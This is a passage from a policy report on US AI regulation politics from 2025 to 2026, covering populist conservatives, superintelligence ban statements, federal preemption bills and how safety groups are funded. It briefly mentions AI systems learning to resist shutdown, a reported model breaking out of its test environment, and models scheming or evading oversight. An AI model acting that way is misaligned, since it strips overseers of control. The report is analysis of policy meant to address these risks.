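Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor at the University of New Mexico who had worked on neural networks as a graduate student, made the argument that Hawley left out. He told a NatCon panel called "AI and the American Soul" that developers train a modern AI system on trillions of words instead of writing its rules line by line, as they would with ordinary software, and that nobody really understands the result or knows how to align it with human interests. He argued that a superintelligence people could not understand or control might therefore exterminate them, and put the chance of this at well over 50 per cent if companies built one.

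Miller also claimed that almost everyone in AI understood that building superintelligence would be "playing Russian roulette with our entire species". That was an exaggeration. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in April 2026 that most AI experts in academia and industry saw no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity, although an expert who rejects those claims could still worry about later systems. Miller's statement that the heads of the leading companies had themselves warned of extinction was better supported. He also said that most AI safety experts put the risk at 20 per cent or more, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people who already fear AI are more likely to become AI safety experts.

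Miller spent only a small part of his talk on extinction. He said people often seemed "weirdly unconcerned" about it, so he would assume that humanity survived and describe what superintelligence would do to education, work, marriage and religion. He compared AI systems to immigrants who would take Americans' jobs, would never assimilate and could multiply into the billions. He said the industry planned to put everybody on welfare, and he accused AI developers of summoning a "sand-god", since silicon comes from sand. Most of these harms could happen even if AI obeyed its owners perfectly, so his listeners could agree with nearly everything he said after the first few minutes without accepting that AI might escape human control.

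His remedy did follow from the extinction argument. He wanted governments to shut down all development of superintelligence worldwide, through regulation and treaties, and he wanted the public to treat its developers as "traitors to our nation". He answered the objection that China would build it anyway by saying that the two countries were racing off a cliff and would have no reason to cheat once they realised it. That answer holds only if both governments believe that nobody could control a superintelligence. A government that thought it had a 90 per cent chance of controlling one might well carry on in secret, and its rival would know it might.

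Miller said afterwards that he had received many good questions, and Joe Allen interviewed him for "War Room". At another panel, Miller took the microphone and confronted Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the data company Palantir. He told Sankar that the AI industry had "virtually no ideological overlap with national conservatism", according to the Institute for Family Studies' *MAGA populists call for holy war against Big Tech* (2025), a partial copy of a report in The Verge. By the end of the conference, hardly anybody seemed to support Sankar. But several speakers thought that AI could do some good, and hostility to Palantir does not show that the audience accepted Miller's estimate of the odds of extinction.

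Steve Bannon gave the closing remarks. He said that AI "could have tremendous upsides" but that the audience was looking into "a bottomless pit", with a downside that nobody understood. He then said that he did not want people in Silicon Valley, whose loyalty to the United States he doubted, making decisions for Americans. The crowd burst into applause. Closing lines usually get applause, so this is weak evidence that his listeners cared more about the people in Silicon Valley than about the dangers of AI.

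### The October 2025 statement

On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Bannon signed it, as did Glenn Beck, the radio host who founded the conservative network Blaze Media. Other signatories included Prince Harry, five Nobel laureates and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*.

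Under the statement, the ban would stay in place until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Both conditions would have to hold, so the ban would continue even if scientists agreed that a design was safe but most voters disliked it. The signatories did not specify how anyone would measure consensus, who would enforce the ban or how it would work abroad. The ban would not cover existing chatbots or any future system short of superintelligence.

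The requirement of safety and control concerns the technology and would bind a careful company or a government laboratory as much as a reckless one, while the requirement of public support concerns who decides. Someone could sign the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* mainly for either reason. Its introduction lists people's concerns, from "human economic obsolescence" and losses of freedom and control to "potential human extinction", and signatories did not have to say which of these worried them.

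Bannon and Beck did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to a Reuters report carried by The Star, *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban* (2025). The ban Bannon signed on to goes further than his position in July, when he objected only to unregulated AI in the hands of a few men, because it would apply no matter who was in charge. It still would not satisfy Allen, who objects on religious grounds even to a superintelligence that is safe and popular.

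Beck's reasons are better documented. He interviewed Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, and urged his audience to sign. The introduction to Beck's *Is Silicon Valley creating our cyborg replacements?!* gives Tegmark's warning that nobody can control superintelligence, then complains that Silicon Valley's elites plan to merge people with machines "without consulting us first".

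In December Beck proposed a constitutional amendment against "artificial personhood", which would permanently deny AI any legal rights, according to Blaze Media's *18 months to dystopia* (2025). Beck was plainly worried about what AI might become, as well as who owned it. But the amendment would do little about loss of control. It could stop an AI system from owning property or going to court, but a system that was already ignoring its operators wouldn't need legal rights to act.

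The statement's prominent signatories did not include the best-known Republican critics of AI in Congress. The Future of Life Institute highlighted seven former members of Congress, from both parties, and no current ones. Neither Hawley nor Marjorie Taylor Greene, who was still in the House, was on its list. Their absence is weak evidence about their beliefs, since members of Congress can take positions in other ways and may avoid petitions they did not write. But the signatories wanted to prevent superintelligence unless both of their conditions were met, and Hawley's bill, introduced three weeks earlier, had not gone that far.

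### What Bannon meant by the demon

Two weeks after the statement appeared, Bannon criticized the industry's leaders on his show. "These people are out of control," he said, in remarks transcribed in Media Matters' *Steve Bannon mocks AI tech sector as "boy geniuses"* (2025). He called them "completely and totally incompetent" outside a narrow area of technology, but did not mention the machines themselves.

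Bannon talked about AI in late December, when Jon Stokes interviewed him for Blaze Media's *Silicon Rebellion*. Stokes co-founded the technology site Ars Technica and now helps run a company that sells AI writing tools. Bannon told him that AI was the most important thing happening "in the history of the homo sapiens" and said, "You can't unwind this." He also said, "We are summoning the demon." Elon Musk, one of the four men Bannon had named in July, used the same phrase about AI in 2014.

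Stokes thought that Bannon had the same threat in mind as Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence would wipe out humanity as a side effect of pursuing some goal of its own. Stokes may be right, but Bannon's words also fit another reading. He said that the Holy Spirit makes people in the image of God, "and now this is man doing it". On this reading, Bannon, like Allen, thinks that making a superintelligence is wrong in itself, whereas Yudkowsky fears that it would not obey.

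Bannon came closer to describing loss of control when he relayed a forecast he said came from the "tech oligarchs", that AI would make all the decisions in less than ten years, followed by the aside, "Let's just hope it's good AI." People who hand over every decision and can only hope for the best have lost control in any ordinary sense. But this could happen gradually, because each step was convenient, without any AI system deceiving them or escaping.

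Bannon also told Stokes that the basic question was "Who controls the country?" and asked whether the "tech bros" or the American people were going to "run the deal". He links this question to the demon through the idea that the change could not be undone. Voters who dislike a tax can elect people to repeal it, so it matters less who wrote it. But if a technology changes the human species and nobody can undo it, the people who make the decision have permanently taken it away from everyone else. The argument is coherent, and it gives people who distrust the technology's owners more reason to fear the technology.

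He returned to both themes in January 2026, in an interview with Allen called "Build the AI Wall". He presented AI as a turning point for the species and a threat to human autonomy, and he complained about the oligarchs who own it, their secrecy and the cost to the public. The title recalls Trump's border wall and suits Miller's comparison of AI to immigration. Like the forecast about decisions, the threat to "autonomy" is ambiguous. It could mean that AI escapes human control, or that people let an obedient assistant choose their job, spouse and vote.

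If a large majority of Americans voted to build a superintelligence under a president Bannon admired, he could accept the answer to his question about who runs the country, but his objection that a superintelligence is a demon would remain. His remarks do not settle which would matter more to him. He also uses whatever arguments are available. Stokes noted that Bannon would tell any reporter who listened that data centres were draining aquifers, though Stokes estimates that they use about 0.2 per cent of the fresh water the country consumes.

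### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

On March 4, 2026, Bannon signed a much longer document, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), along with unions, religious groups and progressives. It had 34 principles under five headings, according to AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026).

The clauses on human control repeat the October demand for a ban on superintelligence, including both of its conditions, and also cover systems well short of superintelligence. They require powerful systems to have an off-switch. They also require independent review of highly autonomous systems before development, unless it is obvious that people can control them, and reviewers must have the power to prohibit such systems. The review requirement goes further than Hawley's bill, under which a company could train a model without telling anyone.

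Another clause forbids companies from designing systems to be capable of copying themselves, improving themselves autonomously or resisting shutdown. The word "designed" could leave a serious gap, because developers train models without specifying every behaviour, and a model might learn to resist shutdown even if nobody designed it to. The company could then truthfully say it had complied. The review before development would help only if the reviewers anticipated this possibility.

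The clauses on companies are closer to what Bannon and Hawley had been saying for years. Developers would be liable for defects and inadequate safety controls. Executives could face criminal penalties if they were responsible for prohibited products aimed at children or for systems that caused catastrophic harm. Companies could not have "undue influence" over the rules that govern them, and the government could not bail them out. Bannon dates his populism to the bank rescues of 2008, so he probably already opposed such bailouts. There is also a clause against legal personhood for AI, which was Beck's cause.

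Signatories on the right included Bannon, Beck, Allen and Miller, as well as Ryan T. Anderson of the Ethics and Public Policy Center, a conservative think tank, and Walter Kim of the National Association of Evangelicals. Those on the left included Rice, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, Progressive Democrats of America and the American Federation of Teachers. The technology arm of the AFL-CIO, the country's largest union federation, also signed. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies had told NatCon in September that conservatives should treat unions as a source of experience with technological change, and six months later he signed alongside union groups. Hawley and Greene were not among the prominent endorsers.

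Ben Cumming, who runs communications at the Future of Life Institute, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that AI was the only issue on which Bannon, Nader, Beck and Senator Bernie Sanders were "fighting for the same thing". They agreed on a list of 34 principles, but a union may have signed it to protect jobs and a pastor to protect family life, with each accepting the rest. The October statement, which Bannon and Beck had also signed, was only about superintelligence, so a signature on it is stronger evidence of what someone thinks about that subject.

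### Disagreement among the populists

Wynton Hall, a conservative author who spoke on the same NatCon panel as Miller, has argued that advocates of redistribution use fear of job losses to promote it. He could cite the Declaration, in which conservatives and unions agreed that the prosperity created by AI "should be shared broadly", though they did not say whether through wages, share ownership or taxes.

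Hall and Miller both dislike the idea of a nation living on government payments, but they draw different conclusions from it. Miller argues that people should stop the AI industry because it plans to put them on mass welfare once the jobs are gone. Hall thinks the prospect of a world without jobs makes people accept welfare, so they should be suspicious of the prediction. His suspicion is reasonable, but the prediction that AI will replace most workers could be correct even if it is politically useful to some people.

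Stokes had another reason to distrust the forecasts. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs, and Stokes observed that Amodei was also telling investors that the company's potential market is all human labour. Hawley used the same figure at NatCon, and his proof was that "the tech titans openly tell us". But he thinks these executives are deceiving the country about nearly everything else, so he needs a reason to believe them about jobs. He might reply that he was treating the forecast as a confession, but that is less convincing when the forecast helps the company raise money. Stokes did expect AI to take many junior jobs, and said his own company had stopped hiring junior programmers.

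Rachel Bovard of the Conservative Partnership Institute, who helped to organise NatCon, disagreed with Bannon about how much AI to oppose. She told the conference that transhumanism was "an existential threat to human dignity", but she was not warning of human extinction. She told Stokes she worried that chatbots could corrupt their users and let in evil spirits, but also that she was "not a complete doomer on AI". At NatCon she called for the United States to stay ahead of its adversaries in AI. Her quarrel with the tech right was largely about leadership. "I don't like Peter Thiel being at the head of my coalition," she said.

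Stokes did not believe in superintelligence, and thought the big AI companies were exaggerating the dangers of their models to get rules that only they could meet. He wanted models that anybody could download, run and change. That position should appeal to populists who mainly distrust concentrated power but alarm those who fear losing control of AI, because nobody can recall a dangerous model once many people have copies. The Declaration opposes AI monopolies and systems without an off-switch, but has no clause on whether companies may release their models for download, so Bannon could sign it without taking a position on that question.

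## The second fight over preemption, July 2025 to December 2026

Three weeks after the Senate rejected the moratorium, the White House proposed a milder version of the same idea. Its AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025 recommended that federal agencies consider a state's AI rules before giving it discretionary money for AI, and hold the money back if the rules might make the funding less effective. The plan also promised not to interfere with sensible state laws that did not unduly restrict innovation, but it did not explain how to tell which laws met that description.

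The plan only advised agencies, so by itself it changed no state law and took away no money. Its vagueness may still have helped the White House, because a governor who does not know which laws will cost the state money has a reason to be careful with all of them.

### Greene's objections

Marjorie Taylor Greene attacked the plan on X the next day. She wrote that she supported Trump, but that the country could compete with China without threatening states' rights, replacing workers on a mass scale or endangering its water supply. When Republicans revived preemption in November, she replied that states must keep the right to make laws on AI "and anything else".

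In those months she objected on the grounds of federalism, jobs, water and "human lives". Unemployment and water shortages are more ordinary dangers than the unknown capabilities she had warned of in June, and "human lives" could cover almost anything. The words "and anything else" show that she would have defended the states on subjects unrelated to AI.

The July statement is probably better evidence of her conviction, because she was still Trump's ally and had something to lose. Trump had already withdrawn his endorsement of her when she made the November statement, and she announced her resignation a few days later.

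### The defence bill

In November, House Republican leaders looked for another bill to carry preemption. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that they were circulating new language to block enforcement of state AI laws. They were considering the National Defense Authorization Act, according to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. Trump publicly backed the push on November 18. Congress passes this defence bill every year, and a member who disliked the AI provision would have had to vote against the whole bill to stop it. Unlike the Action Plan, the provision would have been part of an act of Congress and could have displaced state law directly.

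Republican governors objected again. Ron DeSantis of Florida called the idea a subsidy to Big Tech and said it would stop states from acting against censorship of political speech, apps that prey on children, intellectual property violations, and data centres' demands on power and water. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, who had organised the governors' letter in June, told Republicans to drop the plan and protect children. Both were defending their own powers as well as complaining about the companies, and neither argument depended on AI escaping human control.

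House leaders gave up on the defence bill in early December. Trump then acted without Congress.

### What the executive order could do

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the order's two main measures against state AI laws. The attorney general had to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge those laws in court. States with "onerous" AI laws would also lose access to federal broadband money meant for purposes other than building networks. That money was part of the programme Cruz and Cantwell had argued about in June.

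The order also directed White House officials to recommend a federal law that would preempt conflicting state laws, except those on child safety. The exception addressed one of the strongest objections from the summer, but the order did not apply it to the task force's lawsuits.

A president can direct federal officials but cannot repeal a state law. Acts of Congress, treaties, and rules that agencies issue under powers Congress has given them can displace state law, but an order that merely announces a policy cannot. DeSantis made this point days before Trump signed his order, adding that Congress could in theory preempt the states. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, wrote afterwards that the president had no authority to "eliminate" state laws.

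Suppose a state requires frontier developers to publish a safety plan by March 1. The order does not change that deadline, and the state can still fine a company that misses it. The task force can sue, arguing that the law burdens interstate commerce or conflicts with an existing federal law. The government would have had trouble showing such a conflict, because Congress had passed no general law on frontier AI. If a judge blocks the law while the case continues, the company can ignore the deadline. Otherwise it has to comply, perhaps for years.

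The threat to broadband money was also legally doubtful, because Congress controls federal spending and a state could argue that Congress had never approved the condition. The Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a similar condition five months earlier.

Steve Bannon called the order unenforceable. He said that David Sacks had misled Trump about preemption, and warned that technology executives were turning Trump's base against him. Bannon did not mention the danger of the technology in these remarks, but he may have simply chosen the arguments he knew Trump would listen to.

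### How the threats worked

The order had some effect without a court ruling. According to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026), the threat to broadband money helped persuade Virginia's lawmakers to hold back on AI bills. The Commerce Department had missed its 90-day deadline and had not yet named the laws it considered onerous. In other states, legislators from both parties kept introducing AI bills, and the total continued to rise.

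In Utah, the White House opposed a frontier AI bill proposed by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative. The administration sent a letter calling it "unfixable", and the bill died in the state Senate. Fiefia then defeated a sitting state senator and won a seat in that chamber, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reported. Republican voters in his district evidently did not punish him for opposing the White House, though they may have chosen him for other reasons.

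Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, mainly to prevent discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department challenged it in court. On May 14, 2026, before any judge had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies largely on giving people notice. EPIC complained that the new version removed many important requirements for safety and testing.

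The Federal Trade Commission tried another legal theory, that federal rules could implicitly preempt a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted. On July 1 it voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement setting out that theory. EPIC replied that the commission had no power to preempt state law. In late November, Broadband Breakfast still listed a court ruling on the theory as something to watch for.

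### The White House framework and Blackburn's bill

Only Congress could settle the matter, and on March 20, 2026 the White House published its recommendations for a law setting a "minimally burdensome national standard". According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, the law would have barred states from regulating AI development, on the ground that development is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security. States also could not have penalised developers for other people's unlawful use of their models. They could still have enforced general child protection laws, including against AI-generated sexual images of children.

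The framework therefore left in place the state laws that had caused the most trouble in 2025 but preempted those most relevant to loss of control. A state that requires a company to test for scheming before release is regulating development.

Marsha Blackburn set a similar limit on preemption in her own proposal, which she called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. According to Mondaq's *The Trump America AI Act*, it would preempt state laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. In return, developers would have to publish detailed records of the data they used. Systems that affect matters such as health, jobs or policing would undergo regular audits for bias, including bias based on political affiliation.

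These duties would help the musicians and conservatives whom Blackburn had defended in July 2025. Her willingness to displace state rules on catastrophic risk fits the deal she had made with Cruz. But she also co-sponsored Hawley's Risk Evaluation Act, so she seems to have wanted the federal government to handle such risks. Although she had praised the states for acting when Congress would not, she did not oppose preemption as such.

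### The Obernolte-Trahan draft

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had supported the original moratorium. He spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a preemption bill before he persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. Trahan wrote that the cyberattack capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, announced in April 2026, had motivated her.

On June 4 they and four others, two Republicans and two Democrats, published a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. In *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*, Mitchell (2026) presented it as an answer to the White House's call for a federal standard. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) noted that the White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies, such as those in the draft.

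The draft would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, but they could still regulate how people used and deployed models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Trahan's office expected the draft to displace a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on watermarks. Her office also said the draft would "federalise" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, but that word has no separate meaning in the draft.

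In exchange, frontier developers with revenue above $500 million a year would have to publish plans for dealing with catastrophic risk, including the risk of a model evading oversight while the company used it internally. Independent auditors would check whether these precautions were adequate. A federal office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would license the auditors and receive $100 million a year. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

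This was a much better offer than the 2025 moratorium, which would have blocked state laws without replacing them. People who mainly feared loss of control might accept it if the federal checks were stronger than the state ones they replaced, but those who mainly believed in states' rights would refuse it however good the checks were.

### The case for one set of rules

Supporters of preemption again complained about a patchwork of state rules. This argument is stronger for rules on AI development than for most other parts of AI policy. A company can switch off a chatbot feature in Texas and leave it on in Ohio, but it usually trains one model for the whole country. If one state requires a change to the training and another forbids it, the company cannot satisfy both.

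The burden of conflicting state safety laws was still mostly hypothetical in 2026. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, pointed out that the transparency rules in California, New York and Illinois were substantially identical. Illinois also required audits, but a developer could use much of the same paperwork in all three states. The burden could grow if other states passed different rules, which gave supporters of preemption a reason to want a national rule early.

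Bullock's own reasons for wanting a federal law were more persuasive. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) argued that states lack the staff and expertise to supervise complicated safety work at companies outside their borders. Illinois would require audits, but the companies would choose and pay the auditors, who would compete by being lenient. California's law lets a developer comply with a thin document. Bullock's example was xAI's, which was thin despite Musk's warnings about superintelligence. A federal agency could set minimum standards and withdraw a bad auditor's licence.

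Bullock also thought that Washington needed practice before an emergency. On June 12, eight days after the draft appeared, the Trump administration used export controls to forbid Anthropic from letting foreigners use its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock was unsure whether the decision was wise, but he thought a government that had to improvise such an order clearly needed better law.

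### The reaction to the draft

Most of the safety groups that commented rejected the bargain as written. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called preemption a "generational mistake", and his group ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but said a national standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts" and that states had done far more on child safety and consumer protection.

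Steinhauser's reply would be odd if he were concerned only with loss of control, since child safety laws do nothing about it. He may have cared about both. He also had conservative allies who would not have forgiven him for trading children's protections for audits. If the draft's wording was broad enough to cover child safety laws, as its critics feared, he did not have to choose between the two.

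Bullock thought the wording was too loose. No existing preemption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so nobody could predict how judges would read it. He called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed the preemption. He also wanted protection for employees who report serious dangers even when no law has been broken, and a clear penalty for companies that ignore their auditors.

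Bullock would therefore accept the trade on the right terms. He predicted that an "overwhelming majority" of the AI safety community would support the bill or stay neutral if it clearly displaced only the three state frontier laws. This is the estimate of one lawyer who liked most of the bill, but it suggests that many safety groups opposed preemption for practical reasons. They had defended the states in 2025 because the alternative was no regulation.

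Other opponents of the moratorium had less reason to be interested:

- Greene's principle that states must keep the power to regulate "anything else" as well as AI would rule out the trade entirely. She had left Congress by then and had no vote on it.
- Josh Hawley had told the National Conservatism Conference in 2025 that states should stay free to regulate while Congress worked on its own laws. That position could allow preemption once Congress had passed a law he considered adequate. His own bill would put the testing in a government department, whereas the draft relied on private auditors, and he has distrusted arrangements that companies might capture since at least 2023.
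- Bannon's main slogan against the moratorium, "AI amnesty", fitted the draft less well, because companies would owe something in return. But the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which he had signed in March, demands reviewers who can prohibit a dangerous system, and the draft's auditors could not.
- Blackburn's own bill made a trade of the same general kind, with more for artists and conservatives in it.

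The conclusions about Hawley and Bannon are inferred from positions they took before the draft existed, so they are weaker evidence than a vote. Still, those positions suggest that neither man's objection to preemption was purely about the states. A federal law that was tough enough on the companies might satisfy Hawley, and perhaps Bannon, but it could never satisfy Greene.

The industry was also divided over the draft. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported opposition from groups representing industry, labour and civil society.

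### The FRONTIER Act

On July 23, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the part of the draft on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who co-sponsored it, said that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's test environment that week. She argued that such incidents "shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

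The new bill narrowed the preemption. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic risk in three areas: transparency, independent audits and incident reports. States would keep their general laws, rules for people who use or deploy AI, and laws protecting minors. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets, so the bill came fairly close to the one-for-one trade that Bullock had described.

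The federal requirements also became stronger. The most demanding duties would fall on developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would have to retain an independent verification organisation, a licensed private body with access to unredacted records at any time. If that body found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary.

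The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order could last 45 days and a final one 90, so together they could stop a model for 135 days before the secretary needed new findings. The company could demand a hearing, where the secretary had to justify the order, and could then go to court. Defying an order could cost up to $10 million a day, ten times the minimum fine in Hawley's bill.

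These powers would apply to a careful company as well as a reckless one. Developers would also have to report any "loss of control", but the definitions in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) don't explain the term. A company could therefore argue that it never lost control of an escaped model it caught within an hour. The Act counts evading control as a catastrophic risk only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. Hawley's bill has the opposite fault, a definition that is too broad.

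The standard for acceptable risk is a bigger problem. Under it, a developer's precautions are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage has an expected loss of $10 billion, so it would pass if its expected benefits were $20 billion, even though most of the victims might never have used it. The calculation hardly makes sense for human extinction.

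In ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson objected that companies eager to release their models would make this judgement themselves. The government could halt a dangerous release only by finding that disaster was imminent. He also complained that the bill's preemption would start at once and never expire, while the auditing system would take years to build. Large developers would have a year to publish their first safety plans, so for that year they might face neither the state duties nor the main federal ones.

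Howard Lutnick would also hold the power to suspend models for as long as he stayed commerce secretary. Lutnick had lobbied for the 2025 moratorium, and Bullock described him as sceptical of AI safety concerns. The bill would make these orders the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophe. If Lutnick did not believe a warning, no other department could act on those grounds.

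### Where preemption stood in December 2026

The House sent the bill to two committees on the day Obernolte introduced it, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It had not become law by December and would lapse in January with that Congress's other unfinished bills.

Senators were working on a separate version. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarised a September Reuters report on talks between Republican majority leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would override state AI laws, require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes, and let the government block the release of unsafe models. Companies could challenge a decision in federal court. The senators had not published a text and were still arguing over who would test the models.

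Fifteen months earlier, Cruz had tried to remove state rules without replacing them with federal ones. Now he was discussing a power to stop a model's release, which Hawley's Risk Evaluation Act does not contain. Cruz said he was concerned about biological and nuclear threats, so he may not have come to fear loss of control. But his change shows that supporters of preemption had to offer much more in 2026 than in 2025.

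On November 19, after Democrats had won the House, Trahan published a new outline of her bill with what she called "floor preemption". Federal law would override weaker state laws and leave more protective ones in force. If Congress required companies to report an incident within a week, a state could still require a report within a day. Other laws would be harder to compare. If a state made companies publish their full test results, somebody would have to decide whether that protected the public better or helped hackers.

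A federal floor would largely remove the trade at the centre of the June draft. Greene's objection would be much weaker, since states could always go further, and people who feared loss of control would get the federal checks and keep strong state ones. Developers would lose the single national standard, which had been their main reason to accept new duties.

Trump could veto such a bill. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argued that the threat of a veto would push the new Congress towards light rules. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber, so the Democrats would need many Republican votes.

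## Safety groups and populist conservatives working together

AI safety groups needed Republican votes well before the 2026 elections because Republicans had controlled the White House and both chambers of Congress since January 2025. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the Alliance for Secure AI and Humans First were among the groups that looked for conservatives who would argue for AI safeguards.

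### The Future of Life Institute

In early January 2026, FLI gathered about 90 political, religious and labour figures at a New Orleans Marriott. None of them knew who else was coming until they walked into the room, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026), a partial copy of a report in The Verge. The meeting led to the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which Steve Bannon signed in March.

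FLI also funds conservative work on AI. In July 2026 it published details of a $550,000 grant to the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, for a project called "Pro-Family, Pro-Human AI" (Future of Life Institute's *Institute for Family Studies* (2026)). Since at least September 2025, Michael Toscano, a senior fellow at the think tank, had been urging conservatives to learn from unions about technology.

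The Future of Life Institute (FLI) seems to get most of its own money from Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. He made a large unconditional gift in 2021, part of which serves as an endowment. FLI's *Finances* calls him the institute's largest donor "by far" and says that he has no role in its decisions. It also says that FLI takes no money from Big Tech or from companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, and names Anthropic as an example.

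The Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) audited *Financial Statements* show revenue of $45.4 million in 2025, 99 per cent of it from a single donor. That donor must be the Lightcone Foundation, which gave $45.2 million. FLI's executive director sits on Lightcone's board. Lightcone therefore probably holds what is left of Buterin's gift, though the accounts do not trace the money back to him.

Buterin does not seem to be directing the work with populists. He has said he is no longer closely aligned with FLI, and complained that it moved from a broad existential-risk agenda to cultural and political advocacy about AI. He had expected it to cash in at most $25 million of the tokens he donated, but it raised about $500 million, according to BingX's *Vitalik Buterin clarifies split with Future of Life Institute*.

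### Americans for Responsible Innovation

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, and the technology entrepreneur Eric Gastfriend founded ARI in late 2023. It fought the moratorium alongside Hawley and Bannon, and Carson endorsed Hawley's Risk Evaluation Act. By June 2026 Carson was also an ally of Amy Kremer, the conservative activist who chairs Humans First. Carson compared their coalition to the French resistance, which united ideological opposites against a common threat, according to Raw Story's *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming*, a summary of a Washington Post report.

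*Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), lists the group's main supporters. One is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism that gets its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The others include Omidyar Network, Inclusive Abundance Action and ARI's two founders. ARI says it takes no money from for-profit corporations or from outside the United States.

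Open Philanthropy recommended a grant to ARI of $3 million over two years. A machine-written summary on Impala, a database of non-profits, lists $16.8 million in support from a related fund, but that figure is not reliable because the summary also lists ARI's total 2024 revenue as about $500,000.

### Steinhauser, Kremer and Humans First

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, came from the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement that began in 2009. His group launched its first advertisements, one for each side of politics, on June 30, 2025, the day Marsha Blackburn abandoned her deal with Ted Cruz. The one for Fox News and Newsmax combined the risk of loss of control over AI with the populist complaint about technology companies. It showed Cruz asking Elon Musk about the odds of killer robots annihilating humanity, to which Musk answered, "Likely 20 percent." A clip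 of Bannon on technology companies and productivity followed, according to *New AI safety group launches ad buy to build right-left alliance* (2025).

Steinhauser also helped to find a leader for Humans First. The idea for the group came from talks in the summer of 2025 between Joe Allen, of Bannon's "War Room", and two leaders of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit that does research and lobbying. One of those leaders, Oliver Zhang, incorporated the group with a colleague in January 2026, and CAIS gave it a start-up loan. People at CAIS asked Steinhauser who could lead the conservative half, and he recommended Kremer, according to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*.

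Kremer had run bus tours for the Tea Party and had founded several groups to support Trump. She denied that Trump had lost the 2020 election and helped organise the rally that came before the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021. She did not take part in the attack.

Humans First began as a nonpartisan movement. Kremer led its right wing, and the progressive organiser Alexander McCoy led its left. It held nine town halls in March and asked politicians to refuse money from 11 "Big AI" companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. At one town hall, in a New York church, organisers suggested that AI might surpass human intelligence and kill everyone. Spitfire News found that audience members were worried about entry-level jobs, children's learning and patients who took their problems to chatbots.

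The experiment lasted about a month. In April, Humans First became a purely conservative group with Kremer as its chair, and the left wing began forming a separate organisation. Kremer said the two sides used different language and their supporters would not trust a group with official ties to the other party. According to Transformer, criticism from people close to Trump also played a significant part.

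Humans First had not repaid the loan from CAIS by August, and Kremer would not say how large it was. The group did not answer when Transformer asked whether it had other funders.

### The letter of May 2026

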